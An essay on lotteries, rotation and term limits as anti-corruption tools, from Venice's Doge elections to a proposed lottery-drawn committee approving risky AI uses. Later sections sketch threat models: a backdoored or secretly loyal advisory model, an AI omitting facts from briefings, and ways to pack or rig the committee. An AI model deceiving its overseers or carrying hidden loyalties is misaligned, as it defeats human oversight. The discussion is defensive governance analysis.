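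Venice chose its Doge, the head of state, by alternating lots with votes from 1268 until the republic fell in 1797. *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge* (Molinari, 2019) describes the ten rounds. The first lot picked 30 men from the Great Council of nobles, and a second reduced them to nine. The nine elected 40 others, each of whom needed seven approvals. Further lots and votes produced groups of 12, 25, 9, 45, 11 and finally 41, who elected the Doge with at least 25 votes. No family could have two members on the same committee, and the voters stayed locked in the palace until they had finished.

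The lots made it hard to know whom to bribe. Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, calculated how well the system resisted an attacker who had corrupted part of a large electorate while everyone else united against him. By their formula, the lots reduced the chance of winning for an attacker with 60 percent of the voters to about 67 percent, from certainty under majority voting. But they gave an attacker with 30 percent of the voters about a 19 percent chance, when he would have had none under majority voting.

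The system's effect is harder to determine. Before 1268, seven of the 43 Doges came from the previous Doge's family, compared with two of the 75 afterward. But Mowbray and Gollmann attribute this change to an earlier reform, an eleventh-century ban on Doges naming a co-regent who would succeed them. And of those 75 Doges, 70 came from families that already had seats on the Great Council in 1297. Selection by lot can keep one family from taking over, but everyone chosen still comes from the existing pool.

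### What rotation does to bribery

The German government ordered regular rotation in sensitive posts in 1998. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink 1999; journal version 2004) tested the idea in an experiment at the University of Bonn. In each round, a participant playing a firm could send a bribe of up to nine talers, the experiment's currency, to another playing an official, who received three times the amount. The official then chose between an honest option, which paid both players 36 talers, and a harmful one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30 but took three talers from each of the 16 other people in the session. Whenever an official accepted a bribe, both players had a 0.3 percent chance of losing everything they had earned.

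In some sessions the same firm and official stayed paired for all 30 rounds, while in others the computer formed new pairs every round. Rotation cut the average bribe from 2.93 to 1.65 talers and the share of harmful decisions from 43.3 to 14.3 percent. Officials had less reason to return a favor when the same firm could not reward them in the next round, and firms seem to have expected this.

In later experiments, rotation also reduced corruption among officials, but it did not always reduce the bribes firms offered. In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020), rotation did not change the share of firms offering bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries returned favors less often under rotation, and German firms also offered fewer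 bribes.

These results apply best to corruption that depends on a continuing relationship, such as an auditor who goes easy on the same company every year. They apply less well to a single theft of model weights, for which two key-holders need to trust each other only once. Abbink notes that bribery has influenced the choice of Olympic host cities, even though the same parties don't expect to deal with each other again. His experiment also left out the costs of rotation, such as training people for new posts.

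Banks use a short form of rotation. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996), revised in October 2025, recommends that they keep traders, wire-transfer staff and others in sensitive posts away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks. During that time they may not work remotely, and a colleague must process their daily work. The reason is that most frauds need the wrongdoer's "continual presence". The guidance gives no figures on how many frauds this has exposed, but the reasoning is sound and the measure is cheap. At an AI company, the same rule would force a manager who had been suppressing security alerts to let somebody else see them for two weeks. It would not reveal a backdoor that needed no attention once it was in the model.

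### Conduct in a final term

A term limit can make people behave worse near the end, because they no longer need anyone's approval to stay. Brazilian mayors can serve two consecutive terms, so only first-term mayors can seek immediate re-election. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) used federal audits of local governments to compare first-term and second-term mayors. The share of federal money that went missing was 27 percent lower under first-term mayors. Second-term mayors stole about $55,000 more on average.

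Second-term mayors might differ in other ways, such as by being more skilled politicians, but the result held when Ferraz and Finan compared towns where the incumbent had barely won re-election with towns where he had barely lost. They could not entirely rule out that mayors learn to steal with practice. *Ensaios em Compras Públicas e Economia Política* (Sales, 2024), a doctoral thesis that used more audit data, found smaller effects, statistically significant for only one of three measures, so the original figure may be too high.

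The gap almost disappeared in towns with local media or a public prosecutor. If outsiders are likely to discover misconduct, people have a reason to behave well even when they can't be re-elected. Athens relied on a similar incentive, since nearly every civilian official there was serving a final term and expected an audit.

Both groups of Brazilian mayors worked under the same term limit, so comparing them can't show what a mayor would do after 20 years in office or whether abolishing the limit would reduce corruption.

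### Lots and overconfident leaders

Winning a hard competition may convince people that they deserve special treatment, whereas being chosen by lot might remind them that they were lucky. The University of Basel adopted a system that combined competition with selection by lot in 1718, after powerful families had corrupted its appointments. Professors narrowed the field to at most three qualified candidates, and one was picked by lot.

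Berger, Osterloh and colleagues, in *How to prevent leadership hubris*, tested this method on 864 students in groups of six. Each group took a general-knowledge quiz, and its leader was then either the top scorer, someone drawn by lot from the top three, or someone drawn by lot from all six. The leader divided money between themselves and the other five. One of the two selfish options gave the leader 270 units and each follower 130, and the other gave the leader 370 and each follower 10. Leaders counted as overconfident if they had overestimated their quiz score.

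The study reports the table's figures for overconfident leaders, and its regression results imply the others.

| How the group got its leader | Overconfident leaders who were selfish | Other leaders who were selfish | All leaders who were selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top score | 11 of 28 | 4 of 20 | 15 of 48 |
| Lot among the top three | 3 of 25 | 10 of 23 | 13 of 48 |
| Lot among all six | 6 of 17 | 8 of 31 | 14 of 48 |

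Berger and colleagues emphasize the first column, in which the mixed method did much better than competition. But the other leaders behaved worse under the mixed method, for reasons the study does not explain, and the totals are almost the same. An organization would benefit from the mixed method only if most of its candidates were overconfident. That may be true of people who want to run AI companies, but an experiment on students can't show whether it is.

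The mixed method also produced somewhat less able leaders. Leaders chosen for their top scores answered almost seven more questions correctly than their followers, while those chosen by lot from the top three answered about three and a half more.

The experiment did not test whether selection by lot discourages power-hungry people from seeking office, because the students didn't choose whether to be candidates. Drawing only from volunteers could undo much of the benefit. Suppose one in ten eligible people is power-hungry, and that 80 percent of those people volunteer but only 10 percent of the rest do. A random draw from the volunteers would then pick a power-hungry person 47 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent if everyone eligible had to enter.

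### When an AI system is the institution's memory

People who serve briefly lose their posts just as they become good at them. They also depend on permanent staff, who know where the files are and why past decisions were made. Athens dealt with this dependence partly by rotating the record-keeper too. The city had once elected the clerk in charge of public documents, usually choosing a distinguished man, but by Aristotle's time it chose him by lot.

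Another objection is that departing leaders may pick their own successors, so the same group may keep power. Italian mayors face a two-term limit, but *Separating the Accountability and Competence Effects of Mayors on Municipal Spending* (Boetti, Franzoni and colleagues, 2024) notes that mayors can hand the candidacy to one of their deputies.

An AI system that could answer questions about an organization's records would make the loss of expertise less serious. A new member could ask why the last committee refused a request and get an answer in seconds instead of spending months reading files.

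Relying on an AI system instead of permanent staff to brief newcomers would probably make them more dependent. Permanent staff have different memories and loyalties, so a newcomer who doubts one of them can ask another. A single AI system may give every newcomer the same account. If someone had altered it to leave out an awkward refusal, and everyone who took part in that decision had since left, nobody would notice the gap. Frequent rotation would make such an omission easier to hide, because the witnesses would leave sooner.

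AI could also worsen the problem of chosen successors. A chief executive near the end of a term could shape the system that advises the next one, or give it a secret loyalty, and so keep influence without naming a successor. A Brazilian mayor in a final term has to steal before leaving office, but an executive who had secretly altered a model could benefit from it for years afterwards. An audit at the end of a term should therefore cover the models a leader controlled as well as the accounts.

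An organization could reduce its dependence on the system by keeping the original records where neither the system nor its operators can change them. Departing members could also brief their successors in person, and reviewers could test the system by asking it about old cases whose details they already know.

### A committee for the riskiest uses

Suppose a law requires a committee to approve the riskiest uses of powerful AI, such as copying model weights to a new site, running a model without its biology filters or changing whose instructions it follows.

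The committee would draw its members from a pool of 60 people. Companies, courts, universities and other organizations would nominate them, and each could fill at most 12 places. Everyone in the pool would have to pass the same vetting as a custodian of model weights and show that they could understand a safety report. Wrongly rejecting someone would do less harm here than in hiring, because the person would lose a chance of temporary service rather than a job.

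Nine members would then be drawn by lot. Anyone drawn would have to serve unless they had a good excuse. Athens had a similar rule for its arbitrators, who were men in their sixtieth year and lost their civil rights if they refused. Each member would serve a single three-year term, with three members leaving every year, so six of the nine would always have at least a year's experience. To start the cycle, some of the first members would serve only one or two years. Approval would require seven votes, as in Venice's committees of nine.

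If an attacker controls *a* of the 60 people in the pool, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*, then:

**chance that the attacker controls exactly *k* of the nine = C(*a*, *k*) · C(60 − *a*, 9 − *k*) / C(60, 9)**

Adding up the probabilities for the relevant values of *k* gives the chances for the first committee. Three members are enough to block a request, because only six would be left to approve it.

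| People in the pool whom the attacker controls | Attacker gets seven seats and can approve anything | Attacker gets five seats, enough under majority rule | Attacker gets three seats and can block anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 in 16,000 | 1.2% | 25% |
| 18 | 0.2% | 8% | 55% |
| 30 | 7% | 50% | 93% |

An attacker who controls 12 of the 60 people in the pool would almost never be able to force an approval. The chance rises to about 1 in 4,400 for later committees, whose members come from three separate draws, if the attacker still controls 12 of the 60 at each draw. Blocking an approval is much easier. That is acceptable for requests to copy weights but could be dangerous if the committee also had to approve emergency measures, so it should have no say over shutting a model down.

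This design would prevent a chief executive from appointing friends to the committee and stop members from staying for decades and building a following. People in the pool would gain nothing by campaigning for a seat. Bribing one or two members would achieve nothing unless the attacker already controlled several others.

Packing the pool is the most serious attack that remains. Whoever controls the vetting could reject independent people one at a time and give a security reason for each. An attacker who controlled half the pool would have a 7 percent chance of full control and would almost certainly be able to block requests. Different bodies should therefore handle nominations and vetting, and rejected nominees should have an independent appeal.

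Someone could also rig the draw. From 1328, the lots in Venice were drawn by the first boy a certain official saw after praying at St Mark's on election day. Mowbray and Gollmann point out that a faction could have trained a boy to cheat and sent him to the right place. They suggest combining random numbers from several sources, so that the result is random if any one of them is. Each contributor would have to commit to a number before seeing the others, or the last contributor could choose the winner.

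Once the draw is over, an attacker knows which nine people to bribe or threaten. Athens assigned jurors to courts by lot on the day of the trial, so that nobody could pack a court with jurors they had chosen. A committee could copy this by having more than nine members and drawing nine for each request. But a requester who got a hostile panel might withdraw and try again, so the same panel would have to hear any resubmitted request.

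The company's staff, or its AI system, could mislead an honest committee by leaving facts out of the briefing. Members would need their own technical advisers and the right to question engineers without a manager present. They should also be barred from working for an AI company for a few years after their term, because a member in her last year might otherwise approve a request in order to please a future employer.

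Finally, an executive could act without asking the committee. The committee could prevent some of this by holding shares of the key that unlocks the weights, with at least seven shares needed to use it. That would stop an unauthorized copy of the locked weights, but it would not stop an executive from misusing a model already running.
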